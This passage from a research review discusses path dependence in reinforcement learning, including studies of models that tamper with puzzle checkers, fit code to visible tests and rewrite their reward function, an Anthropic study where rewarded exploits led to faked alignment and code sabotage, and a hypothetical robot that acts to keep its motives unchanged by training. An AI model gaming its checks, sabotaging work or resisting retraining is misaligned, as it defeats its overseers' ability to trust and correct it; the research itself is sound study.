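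A simple calculation suggests why so few examples could matter. If a model exploits the check in 1% of its answers, sampling one answer to each of the 4,000 training puzzles will produce about 40 exploits. If it does so in 1 answer in 100,000, there is a 96% chance that a pass through the puzzles will produce no exploits for the updates to amplify.

Khalifa and colleagues confirmed the role of these examples by removing them. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on the same set without the exploits, its exploit rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the puzzles, the most in any condition they tried. The checker was just as vulnerable, but the model no longer began reinforcement learning with a tendency to exploit it.

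A further experiment varied the share of exploits in the data while holding the number of examples at 2,000. Three small models generally began exploiting earlier when the share was higher. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share affected only when exploitation began, and runs with shares of 5%, 10% and 20% all ended at an exploit rate of about 80%. In the other two models, the share also affected the final rate. With a 5% share, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, whereas larger shares led to rates of 45 to 52%.

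Early examples may also influence which exploit a model learns. After imitating o4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B almost always interfered with the checker. Qwen2.5-3B, which had found its exploit through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the puzzle to one it could solve. The two models have different abilities, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the examples had an effect.

### Carry-over to other tasks

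Khalifa and colleagues also tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. They showed each model a few of the tests and hid the rest. Another language model then judged which answers were tailored to the visible tests instead of solving the problem. The table gives the share of such answers among those that passed the visible tests.

| Model | Before any training | After reinforcement learning |
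|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |

The rate for the third model, Qwen3-8B, was 3% after imitation and 17% after reinforcement learning. The pattern was similar on a second set of programming problems, but the rates were lower.

The models had learned to interfere with a checker in the puzzles, but on HumanEval they fitted their answers to the visible examples. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models carried over a general tendency to exploit the reward, not a specific trick. The judge's labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but labelling errors could not easily explain an increase from 4% to 41%.

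Penalising exploits during training also reduced the carry-over. As the researchers increased the penalty, Qwen2.5-7B's exploit rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%. Prompts that forbade tampering also suppressed exploitation in the puzzles, but with the stricter wording the model stopped solving puzzles altogether.

### Predicting when exploits take over

In the simplest theory, the starting rate of exploitation determines when exploitation becomes dominant. In a two-armed softmax bandit with exact gradients, a better arm that starts at 0.5% takes almost twice as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%. Large models don't follow this rule reliably. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) define the *onset* as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are exploits. They found that a model that exploited more often before training could reach onset much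 later than one that exploited less often.

The study covers 325 runs on programming problems, with two kinds of loophole and two sizes of Qwen3 model. When exploitation began depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem, and it also varied between runs with identical settings. It began earlier with more answers per problem, presumably because a rare exploit turns up sooner in larger groups.

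SimHack, their simulator, predicts the onset before a run begins. It doesn't represent the network's weights. For each training problem it stores three probabilities, those of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else, and it then repeats two steps:

1. It draws a group of answers for each scheduled problem at random from these probabilities.
2. It adjusts the probabilities for all the problems, using coefficients that describe how a rewarded answer to one problem affects the others.

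The coefficients come from ten real runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The starting probabilities come from sampling the larger, 4-billion-parameter model before any reinforcement learning. The simulator runs 100 times for each recipe, or planned set of training choices, and produces a distribution of onsets.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva tested it on eight recipes for the larger model, each of which they had also run ten times for real.

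| Prediction from | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The rank correlation measures how well a method orders the recipes from earliest to latest onset, where 1 is a perfect order. For one recipe, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because exploits never became dominant in any run and every onset was set to the final step. Without that recipe, the average errors are about 12.9% and 26.9%.

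The second row shows how much chance matters. Using five real runs to predict the median of five others with the same model and settings still gave an average error of almost 25%, and the error was above 40% in two recipes. A developer who trains once could therefore see an onset far from the typical one.

The starting probabilities and the recipe largely determine when exploits typically begin, and random sampling determines how much earlier or later they begin in a particular run. If the timing were mostly accidental, no method could rank the recipes in advance. Ten runs of a small model could also supply the coefficients for a larger one, which suggests that exploits spread according to similar rules in both.

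Behaviours that were common at the start didn't always become dominant. Under the loophole that rewarded programs for passing only the visible examples, ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass were fairly common at first. Programs written just to reproduce the examples were much rarer, but they became dominant. SimHack attributes this kind of growth partly to a few influential problems, where rewarding an exploit makes exploits more likely on many other problems.

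These predictions concern known loopholes in a fixed set of problems, and the reference runs already contained the exploits. The simulator can't predict whether a model will discover an exploit that no reference run contained.

Developers could considerably change when exploits took over by reordering the problems. Starting with the easiest problems, a common practice, led to an earlier takeover than many other orders. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva suggest that this leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few honest successes compete with the exploits. They used the simulator to choose four orders that should delay the takeover, then trained real models with them. On average, the takeover came 96.6% later than under four standard orders, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before it.

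## Different runs, different strategies

When Deng, Bie and Ponomareva repeated a single training recipe, exploits took over at quite different points across runs. Researchers had already seen this kind of variation in older reinforcement learning algorithms, and mostly studied it through scores. But two runs with the same score can still behave differently, and researchers can't tell from the size of a difference which part of training produced it.

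### Scores from identical settings

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. They split the ten runs into two groups of five, and the groups' learning curves differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016).

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) report the same two figures in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*. The papers share authors, so they probably describe the same experiment. On Hopper, a one-legged body, Islam and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.18).

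If the test's assumptions held, a random split of ten interchangeable runs would give a p-value as low as 0.0016 only about once in 600 tries. So either the split was unlucky or five runs per group were too few for the test to be reliable. The experiment shows that seeds alone can produce a convincing but false difference between two methods, though not how often this happens.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two algorithms on HalfCheetah with five seeds each and got p = 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05, although the algorithms perform equally well. Too few seeds can also hide a real difference. If one algorithm is better than another by one standard deviation of the scores between runs, a standard power calculation gives a 29% chance of detecting the difference with five seeds each. An 80% chance takes about 17 seeds each, or about 64 if the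 difference is half as large. Colas and colleagues report that every paper reviewed by Henderson and colleagues used five seeds or fewer.

Some of the variation in scores occurs within individual trained agents, not between runs. Clary, Foley and colleagues (*Let's Play Again*, 2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had every agent play 100 games. In some cases the ten agents had similar, wide score distributions, so a researcher who sampled only a few games per agent could mistake the spread within each agent for a difference between seeds. One algorithm's scores on Q\*bert fell into two clusters, and its mean of 2,425 was among the agents' least likely scores. On Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when the researchers pooled the agents' scores.

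These studies used small networks and algorithms from before 2019. Language-model training is more expensive to repeat, and Jia et al. and Tai et al. both compared methods with a single run per setting. The repeated runs behind SimHack suggest that relying on one run is risky.

### Conventions in Hanabi

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can reach similar scores with very different strategies. The clearest evidence comes from cooperative games, where researchers can pair agents from separate runs and test whether their strategies are compatible.

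Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they receive its value. Otherwise they receive nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. In *self-play*, where an agent trains with a copy of itself, the pair soon settles on one of the nine and earns 1 every time. An early match on any lever makes both copies choose it more often, so the lever they settle on depends on chance. Two agents from separate runs then agree about one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would have earned 0.9 if both had chosen the tenth lever.

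Hanabi is a card game with the same difficulty on a larger scale. Players can see each other's cards but not their own, and they can give each other a limited number of hints about colours and ranks. Together they try to play the cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. Partners who have agreed on conventions can convey more with a hint than its literal content, and agents trained in self-play invent such conventions. Hu and colleagues describe one agent that hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. The partner, from another run, took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

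One experiment trained 12 agents with each of four methods and measured *cross-play*, the score when agents from different runs play together. SAD is a self-play method for Hanabi, and an auxiliary task trains the network to predict which cards it can safely play or discard.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
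| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

SAD agents trained from different seeds score 24 in self-play but 2.5 when paired with each other. Their self-play scores are almost identical, so a plot of training performance would not show that the seed matters. Each pair's conventions are a self-confirming equilibrium, because neither partner ever plays with an agent that would interpret a hint differently.

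Not all of the gap comes from seeds, since the 12 agents in each group had four network architectures with three seeds each. Hu and colleagues also report one self-play agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. They had picked that agent for its high cross-play score, so its drop probably understates the typical effect of changing the seed. A single agent can also lower the average substantially. Removing the worst of the 12 agents trained with the auxiliary task raised cross-play from 17.65 to 21.09.

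### Making separate runs compatible

*Other-play*, Hu and colleagues' remedy, changes what an agent trains against. In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, because swapping red and blue everywhere leaves the rules and the score the same. Let Φ be the set of all such relabellings. The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

where J is the expected return, π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, and φ relabels the second player's colours at random. A convention that gives blue a special meaning now fails, because the partner's blue may be the first player's red. In the lever game, relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers, so the agents learn to choose the tenth.

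Other-play removes only conventions that depend on the relabelled features, and the designer has to supply the relabellings. Two agents can still disagree about a convention that treats all colours alike. For example, one other-play agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents in three-player Hanabi scored 23.98 in self-play but 17.36 in cross-play. The first level of the paper's own method, which uses no conventions, scored lower in self-play (20.52) but higher in cross-play (20.41).

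A strong entropy bonus can also make separate runs learn the same policy. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves this for Dec-POMDPs, cooperative tasks in which each agent sees only part of the situation. If each action has its own logit in each situation, the gradient is exact and the bonus is large enough, every starting policy leads to the same final one. However, the bonus also changes what the agents learn.

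In the lever game, for example, a large bonus makes both players choose nearly at random. Each of the nine highest-paying levers is then worth about 0.1 on average, and the tenth about 0.09. Every run therefore reaches a policy that gives the tenth lever the lowest probability, although agreeing on that lever would be best. The paper acknowledges that this method can't find the best compatible policy in some tasks. Even so, raising the bonus and having the trained agents always take their most likely action gave a new best result for cross-play between seeds in Hanabi.

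Recent measurements suggest that, at least in one game, varying the seed captures most of the variation that other details of training would add. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained other-play agents on Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They varied details that independent programmers might choose differently, such as the learning-rate schedule and weight initialisation, and trained eight seeds of each version. Eleven of the 22 versions played well enough with themselves to be worth comparing. Agents of the same version with different seeds averaged 4.89 when playing together, and agents of different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

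The cross-play scores clustered around several values, so an experiment with only a few seeds could easily miss a cluster. In one version, three of the eight seeds produced clearly weaker agents. Wolski and colleagues tested one game, one base algorithm and one remedy. A single run took up to nine hours on a graphics processor.

Language models may be less prone to incompatible conventions, because they first train on similar text. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) paired two models that had not trained together, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and OpenAI's o4-mini, in Hanabi. The models averaged 14.9 and 11.3 with copies of themselves, and mixed teams scored in between. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. The study compared two different products rather than two runs of one, and neither model trained specifically on Hanabi with the other. It therefore provides little evidence about how reinforcement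 learning would change their conventions.

### One maze, several habits

An agent that plays alone has no partner to expose its habits, so its differences from other runs may show only in unfamiliar situations. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained PPO agents to reach a yellow line in small mazes, then tested them in mazes that contained two other objects, such as a yellow gem and a line of another colour. Each experiment tested 100 agents, which differed only in their seed, on the same 1,000 new mazes.

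Most of the agents were still competent in the new mazes. A trained agent typically reached an object in about four steps, compared with 96 for random movement. But given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents preferred the line and others the gem. An agent heading straight for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted 80% as a full preference.

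The cause seems to be that images reach the network as separate red, green and blue channels. A yellow line appears in both the red and the green channel, so an agent can find it through either and earn full reward in training. An agent that relies on the red channel will see a yellow gem but not a green line. When agents had to choose between a red line and a green one in mazes with black backgrounds, about as many preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between these two lines predicted its preference between a gem and a red line fairly well (R² = 0.56).

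Some habits were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, a researcher who trains five agents has about a 1% chance of seeing one, and would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance.

Govoni and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning papers usually report only the average or best run, which hides differences between runs. They are also unsure whether randomness alone can consistently produce differences as wide as those between individual animals.

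### Initial weights and first actions

The seed in the maze experiments set both the networks' initial weights and the mazes they trained on, so the experiments can't show which of the two caused an agent's habit. The initial weights could cause a habit by making an agent favour some trajectories before it has learned anything.

Adamczyk (2025), in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, studied this in a toy world where an untrained network chooses how to move. A network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so an agent that moves a short distance will choose nearly the same movement again. If its first action moves it by c, its position after t steps is close to a straight line:

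$$\big|(s_t-s_0)-ct\big|\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\delta\,L_a L_\pi\,t^2.$$

Here s₀ is the starting position, δ is the longest distance the agent can move in one step, L_a limits how much a change in action can affect the next position, and L_π limits how fast the network's action can change with position. If δ and c are 0.1, L_a is 1 and L_π is 0.02, the agent travels about 1 unit in ten steps and strays at most 0.1 from the line. After 50 steps it could be as much as 2.5 units off a line of length 5.

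An agent that always starts in the same place and fills its replay buffer by acting on one untrained network follows much the same route every time, and a different seed gives a different route. In Adamczyk's simulation, such an agent often missed a narrow gap in a wall. Drawing new random weights at every step got it through, but slowly. Using one network for the first steps and then switching to new weights worked better. The study involved no training, so it doesn't show how long these initial preferences last once training begins.

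*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) tested whether the start of a run affects its final score. The experiment used DrQ-v2, an agent that learns simulated movement tasks from images, on the five tasks with the most variable results. Each task had ten pairs of runs. The two runs in a pair shared the same initial weights and first batch of experience but differed in all other random choices. The correlation between the scores of paired runs was close to zero on every task, whereas it would have been about 0.5 if the shared start accounted for half the variation in scores.

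This doesn't contradict Adamczyk, because DrQ-v2 collects its first experience with random actions, not with its untrained network. The result is evidence against the idea that some initial weights are lucky, at least for this agent. But early training still mattered. On a walking task, most of the variation came from a few runs that failed to learn in the first 500 episodes, and most of those hadn't recovered 500 episodes later. The paired runs had the same starting point but could still diverge soon after it.

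### Failures inside the network

Bjorck and colleagues traced many failed runs of DrQ-v2 to its network, which uses the tanh function to squeeze each action into the range from −1 to 1. The slope of tanh is 1 − a² when its output is a. At an output of 0.5 the slope is 0.75, but at 0.999 it is 0.002, so hardly any gradient reaches the weights that produce the action. All the runs they examined began with actions close to the limits. Most moved away from them, but the failed runs stayed there throughout training.

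The task did not require a flawless policy, because mixing random actions into a good one lowered its reward only gradually. Giving the agents image-processing layers from a successful run did little to reduce the variation in results. The standard deviation, averaged across the five tasks, was 181 without these layers and 174 with them.

Dividing the features before the network's last layer by their length did help, and Hussing and colleagues later did the same for critics. With this and other changes, the standard deviation of the scores fell by a factor of more than three, averaged over 21 tasks, and average reward rose. So high variance in scores is at least partly avoidable, and some of what looks like luck in exploration comes from an unstable network. Bjorck and colleagues measured only reward, so their results don't show whether the successful agents learned to move in the same way.

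### Changing only the agent's actions

The best way to isolate the data loop is to start several agents with the same weights in the same environment and vary only the random numbers that pick their exploratory actions. Any later difference between the agents must then have started with differences in the data they gathered.

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a deep Q-learning agent on the Atari game Breakout. They first removed every source of randomness, so that repeated runs ended with identical weights. They then let one source vary at a time, training five agents for 20 million steps in each group:

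- the exploratory actions;
- the initial weights;
- the order in which the agent draws batches from its replay buffer;
- the environment, which sometimes repeated the agent's previous action;
- the graphics processor's arithmetic, whose rounding can differ slightly between runs.

Nagarajan and colleagues found that a single source of randomness could change performance substantially. They attribute this to a cascade in which a small difference in early experience changes the policy, which changes the next experience, and so on. But five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread in scores. If the scores are bell-shaped, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one, so the sources are hard to rank. The experiment also compared scores, not strategies, so it doesn't show whether agents that differed only in their exploration ended up playing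 Breakout in different ways.

Numerical error can make runs diverge in the same way. Suppose rounding changes a weight by one part in ten million, and the difference grows by 1% with every update. After about 1,600 updates, the difference will be as large as the weight itself. Long before that, it can reverse the order of two nearly equal action values, so the agent chooses a different action. Nagarajan and colleagues' deterministic program gave different learning curves on two machines, even with all the seeds fixed.

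Variation between seeds shows that training is sensitive to chance, which is path dependence in Hebbar and Hubinger's sense, but it doesn't show that the agent's early behaviour caused the variation. A random event late in training, an unstable network or a primacy bias could have the same effect. Networks can also end up different when they train on the same data, as Ostrovski and colleagues' tandem networks did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite similar results in supervised learning, where models retrained with a new seed score the same on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data.

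A stricter test would therefore compare two conditions, both using agents that start with identical weights but whose data come from different random exploratory actions. In the first, each agent learns from its own experience. In the second, a fixed policy gathers the experience for each agent, so the agent's behaviour doesn't affect its data. If the agents diverge much further in the first condition, the feedback between behaviour and data is amplifying the difference. Measuring strategies as well as scores would need something like cross-play or the two-object mazes.

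Agreement between seeds is also weak evidence that a result doesn't depend on the details of training, because all the runs share the designer's choices. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on textured backgrounds, and most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which looked like a general preference for colour over shape. When the researchers retrained the agents on plain black backgrounds, these preferences looked much more like the agents' mixed preferences between the gem and a green line. They think the textures, which were not equally strong in all three colour channels, had pushed most of the earlier agents towards the same channel.

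## From early habits to learned goals

Many of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents moved efficiently through unfamiliar mazes, but some headed for the gem and others for the line. They differed much more in what they pursued than in skill. A designer will usually notice an agent that performs badly, but an agent that competently pursues the wrong thing can pass every test in which the wrong thing and the right thing coincide. Researchers use an agent's *goals* to mean, roughly, whatever it reliably steers towards, including in situations it never met in training.

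### Habits that hold only on the usual route

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* that an agent can create a misleading pattern in its own data. They call this *policy confounding*. The pattern links the agent's observations to its rewards but holds only along the trajectories that the current policy produces.

Their main example is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at its right-hand end.

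1. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start. Reaching the goal of that colour pays 1, reaching the other costs 1, and every step costs 0.1. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only once, although it can remember past observations.
2. At first the agent wanders, so it may reach any square after either signal. To choose the correct goal, it has to remember the signal.
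3. It then finds the shortest routes. After a green signal it goes up at once and follows the upper route, and after a purple signal it goes down and follows the lower one.
4. Every visit to the upper route now follows a green signal. The agent's location is enough to pick the correct goal, so its network can ignore the remembered signal without losing any reward.
5. For the test, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from one route to the other. An agent that saw green and slipped to the lower route can no longer tell which goal is correct.

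Suau and colleagues checked that the network had stopped using the signal. At several points in training, they switched the remembered signal from green to purple and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps, the switch had a large effect at the upper route's last square, where the agent has to choose a goal. The effect was weaker after 30,000 steps and was gone by 100,000.

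The agent had therefore learned the correct rule and then replaced it with a habit. The habit formed when the agent committed to its routes, unlike an early accident that persists. Suau and colleagues therefore expect most policy confounding to appear late in training. They also suggest that an early, random policy may create false patterns that are hard for a network to unlearn, and that this may be one cause of the primacy bias, but they didn't test this.

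Chance could still affect whether the agent can ignore the signal. The maze has other pairs of shortest routes, and if the agent happened to settle on two that overlap, it would have to keep remembering the signal.

The formal definition concerns a *representation* Φ, which keeps some of the variables that make up a state s and discards the rest. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

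$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\;\neq\;R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a),$$

or if the same kind of difference appears in the probabilities of the next state. The left side is the reward when the policy itself brings the agent to a state with those values. On the right, "do" means setting the kept variables by intervention, so that every state with those values counts, including states that the policy never visits. For an agent that keeps only its location, the left side is 1 at the green goal, because it goes there only after a green signal. Under intervention the reward could be 1 or −1.

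Suau and colleagues trained PPO and a deep Q-learning agent (DQN) on three gridworld mazes, with ten seeds each. PPO's return in the altered mazes rose at first, then fell as the agent committed to one route. DQN with a replay buffer of 100,000 steps played optimally in the original and altered versions of each maze, because its buffer still held episodes from older policies. With a buffer of 10,000 steps, DQN also got worse in the altered mazes.

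Random actions helped in two of the three environments. In the maze with coloured goals, DQN kept its ability to cope with the ice, even with the small buffer, if it kept taking random actions 10% of the time. PPO kept it if random actions replaced its own 20% of the time. Random actions didn't help in a corridor where the agent has to collect a key at one end and open a door at the other. The agent cannot see whether it has the key, and in the test it starts close to the door without one. It probably didn't learn to handle this because it always starts beside the key during training, so even with random actions it seldom reaches the door without it.

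When there is only a little randomness, the agent gains little by remembering the signal. If random actions move the agent onto the other route in 1% of episodes, ignoring the signal turns a reward of 1 into −1 in those episodes. This lowers the average reward per episode by 0.02, a fifth of the penalty for a single step. If the agent changes routes in 10% of episodes, the average falls by 0.2.

Suau and colleagues cite agents that learned similar habits in larger environments, using a game's timer or the clouds in its background as cues for what to do next. They make no claim about how common policy confounding is in realistic settings.

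They also imagine an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. The longer route to the coffee machine passes through the printer room, so the robot normally enters that room only to make copies. One day the direct corridor is blocked. The robot is sent for coffee, goes through the printer room, and comes back with copies. To an observer, the robot would seem to have changed its goal, although it was following a habit that had always worked.

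### Early rewards as the source of motives

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, think that rewarded habits grow into motives. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set out this view for people and machines in *Shard Theory*, a series of forum posts. A *shard* is an influence on decisions, shaped by past rewards, that becomes active in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system responds by strengthening the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. With repetition, these thoughts become a lasting influence in favour of friendship.

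In his contribution to the series, Turner starts from the policy gradient, where the return only scales the updates. He argues that reward therefore "chisels" habits of thought into the network, and that nothing in the formula requires the agent to value reward itself. He defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

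His example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever the network was computing at the time, which mostly concerned the rubbish and the bin. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button and could press it itself. But doing so would train it to care about the button instead of rubbish, and it would then put less rubbish in bins. Because the robot currently cares about rubbish, it has no reason to press the button.

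In reply to the standard objection that reinforcement learning provably converges to the policy with the most reward, Turner argues that the proofs assume the agent tries everything. Suppose a very pleasurable drug exists on the other side of the world. An algorithm with complete knowledge of the world would send a person there, but real people don't sample every drug, and many avoid drugs because of what they already care about. Learners in the theory of incomplete learning also stop short of the best option, but they do so because they judge that more information isn't worth what they would give up to get it, whereas Turner's agents don't explore an option because their existing motives oppose it.

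Turner illustrates the process with an invented story about a robot that comes to value diamonds, though he stresses that many of the details are probably wrong. The robot's network has already learned about the world from video, text and human demonstrations, so it starts with a concept of a diamond.

- *Early rewards.* Its trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other objects. The simplest change to the network that fits these rewards is a rule such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it".
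- *Harder tasks.* They then give it mazes, chess games and other problems, each of which ends with a diamond and a reward. The robot's interest in diamonds contributes to every success, so every update strengthens it, whereas skill at mazes benefits only from mazes.
- *Self-protection.* Eventually the robot understands that further training could change its motives. It predicts that a robot with different motives would collect fewer diamonds, so it chooses actions that keep its motives as they are.

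The agent's first motive affects which situations it seeks, and so which of its behaviours later rewards strengthen. In the last stage of the story, the agent also influences its training on purpose. Researchers have separately studied models that deliberately restrict their own exploration to influence how training changes them.

A reader of the series proposed an experiment on whether motives can resist new rewards. An agent first learns to jump high for reward. The designer then adds green potions that weaken its jump but multiply its rewards enough to increase the total. The reader tentatively predicted that the agent would try a green potion and then avoid them, because it would already be motivated to jump high.

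A plain policy gradient would make drinking the potion more likely after each rewarded try, so the prediction depends on the agent learning what the potion does to its jump before that habit becomes strong. Another reader pointed out that an agent's predictions about such effects can change faster than the habits that reward strengthens. The proposer hadn't yet run the experiment when someone later asked about the results.

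### Training data that the model produces

Some readers who discussed path dependence on the same forums pointed to the data loop. One expected most safety-relevant path dependence to come from this loop, and counted a model's influence on how its trainers judge its answers as part of it. Another added that language models trained on their own written reasoning have a similar loop, even without standard reinforcement learning.

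A third reader suggested why reinforcement learning differs from ordinary supervised learning. With exact gradients and very many weights, a network can nearly always find some direction out of a poor solution. In reinforcement learning, the data a policy collects can keep it where it is, as in a self-confirming equilibrium. The reader then proposed, half seriously, giving language models more influence over their future training data, so that designers could steer them into a desirable equilibrium.

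Hebbar and Hubinger described what this could mean for safety. Training might produce a model that accepts correction or one that only pretends to. If early training determines which, developers could examine a model halfway through training, when it is simpler and less capable, and expect the result to hold at the end. If late training reorganises the network, a model could pass the same check but the result might no longer hold by the end.

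High path dependence would also have a drawback, because laboratories might have to copy one another's methods very exactly to get a model with the same goals.

### Rewarded exploits and wider misbehaviour

Turner's conclusion that agents won't primarily value reward is controversial. A question on the same forum, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner accepts that the algorithm matters. An agent that searches through possible futures for the one with the highest predicted reward is much closer to a reward optimiser than one whose network simply outputs an action.

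In 2025, Turner also withdrew one of his arguments, which assumed that a network can't connect its actions with reward early in training because it doesn't yet know what reward is. A language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. It may already produce reasoning about how to score well, and the updates can strengthen that reasoning along with its other behaviour. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce them by itself.

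He distinguishes reward optimisation from the exploits that language models commonly learn, such as hard-coding the answers to visible tests. A model may exploit a badly written specification without valuing the reward signal. He supports this with an Anthropic experiment that led Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, which it did in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. The model's written reasoning doesn't establish its motive, because a sentence such as "to get a higher reward, I should do this" could be loose wording, an imitation of text about AI, a step towards some other goal or a sign that the model values reward.

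A November 2025 study by Anthropic suggests that rewarded exploits can change more than the behaviour that earned the reward. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to exploit rewards, then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's own production training. The model learned to use the exploits, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training hadn't rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, including code for the study itself. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

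When the researchers changed the training prompt to present exploits as acceptable, the model still learned to exploit the rewards, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Since the model learned to exploit in both cases, its behaviour elsewhere depended on more than the kind of behaviour being rewarded. This fits the view that an update strengthens the reasoning behind an action along with the action. Rewarding a model for exploiting a test against instructions may strengthen a general tendency to break rules, whereas exploiting it with permission doesn't involve breaking any.

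Another explanation is that pretraining text links cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour, so that training a model to do one brings out the others. If so, the wider misbehaviour comes from associations the model already had, and the order of events in reinforcement learning matters less. Both explanations could be true, because a change of prompt could affect both what the model reasons about and which associations it draws on. Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle-trained models also carried exploitation over to ordinary programming, but that effect was narrower and doesn't show whether the models' aims had changed.

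### Reasons to expect similar goals

Exploration is the simplest reason to expect early habits to disappear. An agent that keeps visiting both routes through the maze has to keep remembering the signal. But exploration only helps if agents with different goals would sometimes get different rewards in the training environment. If the only red object in every training maze is also the target, an agent that pursues red objects gets the same reward as one that pursues the target, however much they explore. More varied training environments would give the two agents different rewards.

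Strong optimisation might also erase early differences. Hebbar and Hubinger describe a network that develops general reasoning late in training. This reasoning replaces the network's earlier, cruder mechanisms because it handles more cases with fewer weights. Any goals that depended on the old mechanisms could disappear with them. There is a precedent in language models, where models of many sizes abruptly develop *induction heads*, components that continue repeated patterns, at around the same point in training.

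A reader of Turner's diamond story questioned whether early motives have any advantage. Turner assumes that training elaborates the motives that already work, but at each unit of a network, gradient descent strengthens every input that would have helped produce the rewarded action, whether or not the agent had been relying on it.

Suppose early training has left an agent with a weight of 1.0 on "it is a diamond" and 0.1 on "it is shiny", and every object rewarded after that is both.

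| | Diamond | Shiny | Chance of choosing a dull diamond over shiny glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| After early training | 1.0 | 0.1 | 71% |
| After more training, one layer | 3.0 | 2.1 | 71% |
| After more training, two layers | 4.6 | 0.5 | 98% |

If the agent's tendency to approach is just the sum of the two weights, each update adds the same amount to both. The diamond weight stays 0.9 ahead, but its lead shrinks in relative terms. If each feature instead passes through two layers, its strength is the product of two weights. When those are equal, each update raises the strength in proportion to its current size, so the diamond's early lead keeps growing. Both agents are equally drawn to a shiny diamond, and their rewards would not distinguish them. Large networks have many layers but are far more complicated, so the example doesn't settle which pattern they follow.

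The same reader expected path dependence to shrink in very large networks, because each update changes the weights only slightly and the network responds almost linearly, much as in the one-layer case. But the reader added that larger networks usually train on more data, so the small changes may add up to as much as before.

In reply to the worry that training would find and exploit errors in the reward, Turner argued that an on-policy algorithm doesn't search for the highest-scoring policy. An agent learns to exploit only the errors it happens to encounter while exploring.

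A shared pretrained start is the third reason to expect runs to agree. Two runs that begin from the same language model start with the same concepts and habits, and can reach the same exploits. SimHack's accurate forecasts suggest that a training recipe's typical outcome can be quite regular even when its timing varies. But a shared start makes runs agree on whatever it contains, good or bad. Khalifa and colleagues' models imitated examples that included a small share of exploits, which was enough to send several of the models towards exploitation. The outcome then depends on choices that developers made earlier rather than on chance events in reinforcement learning.

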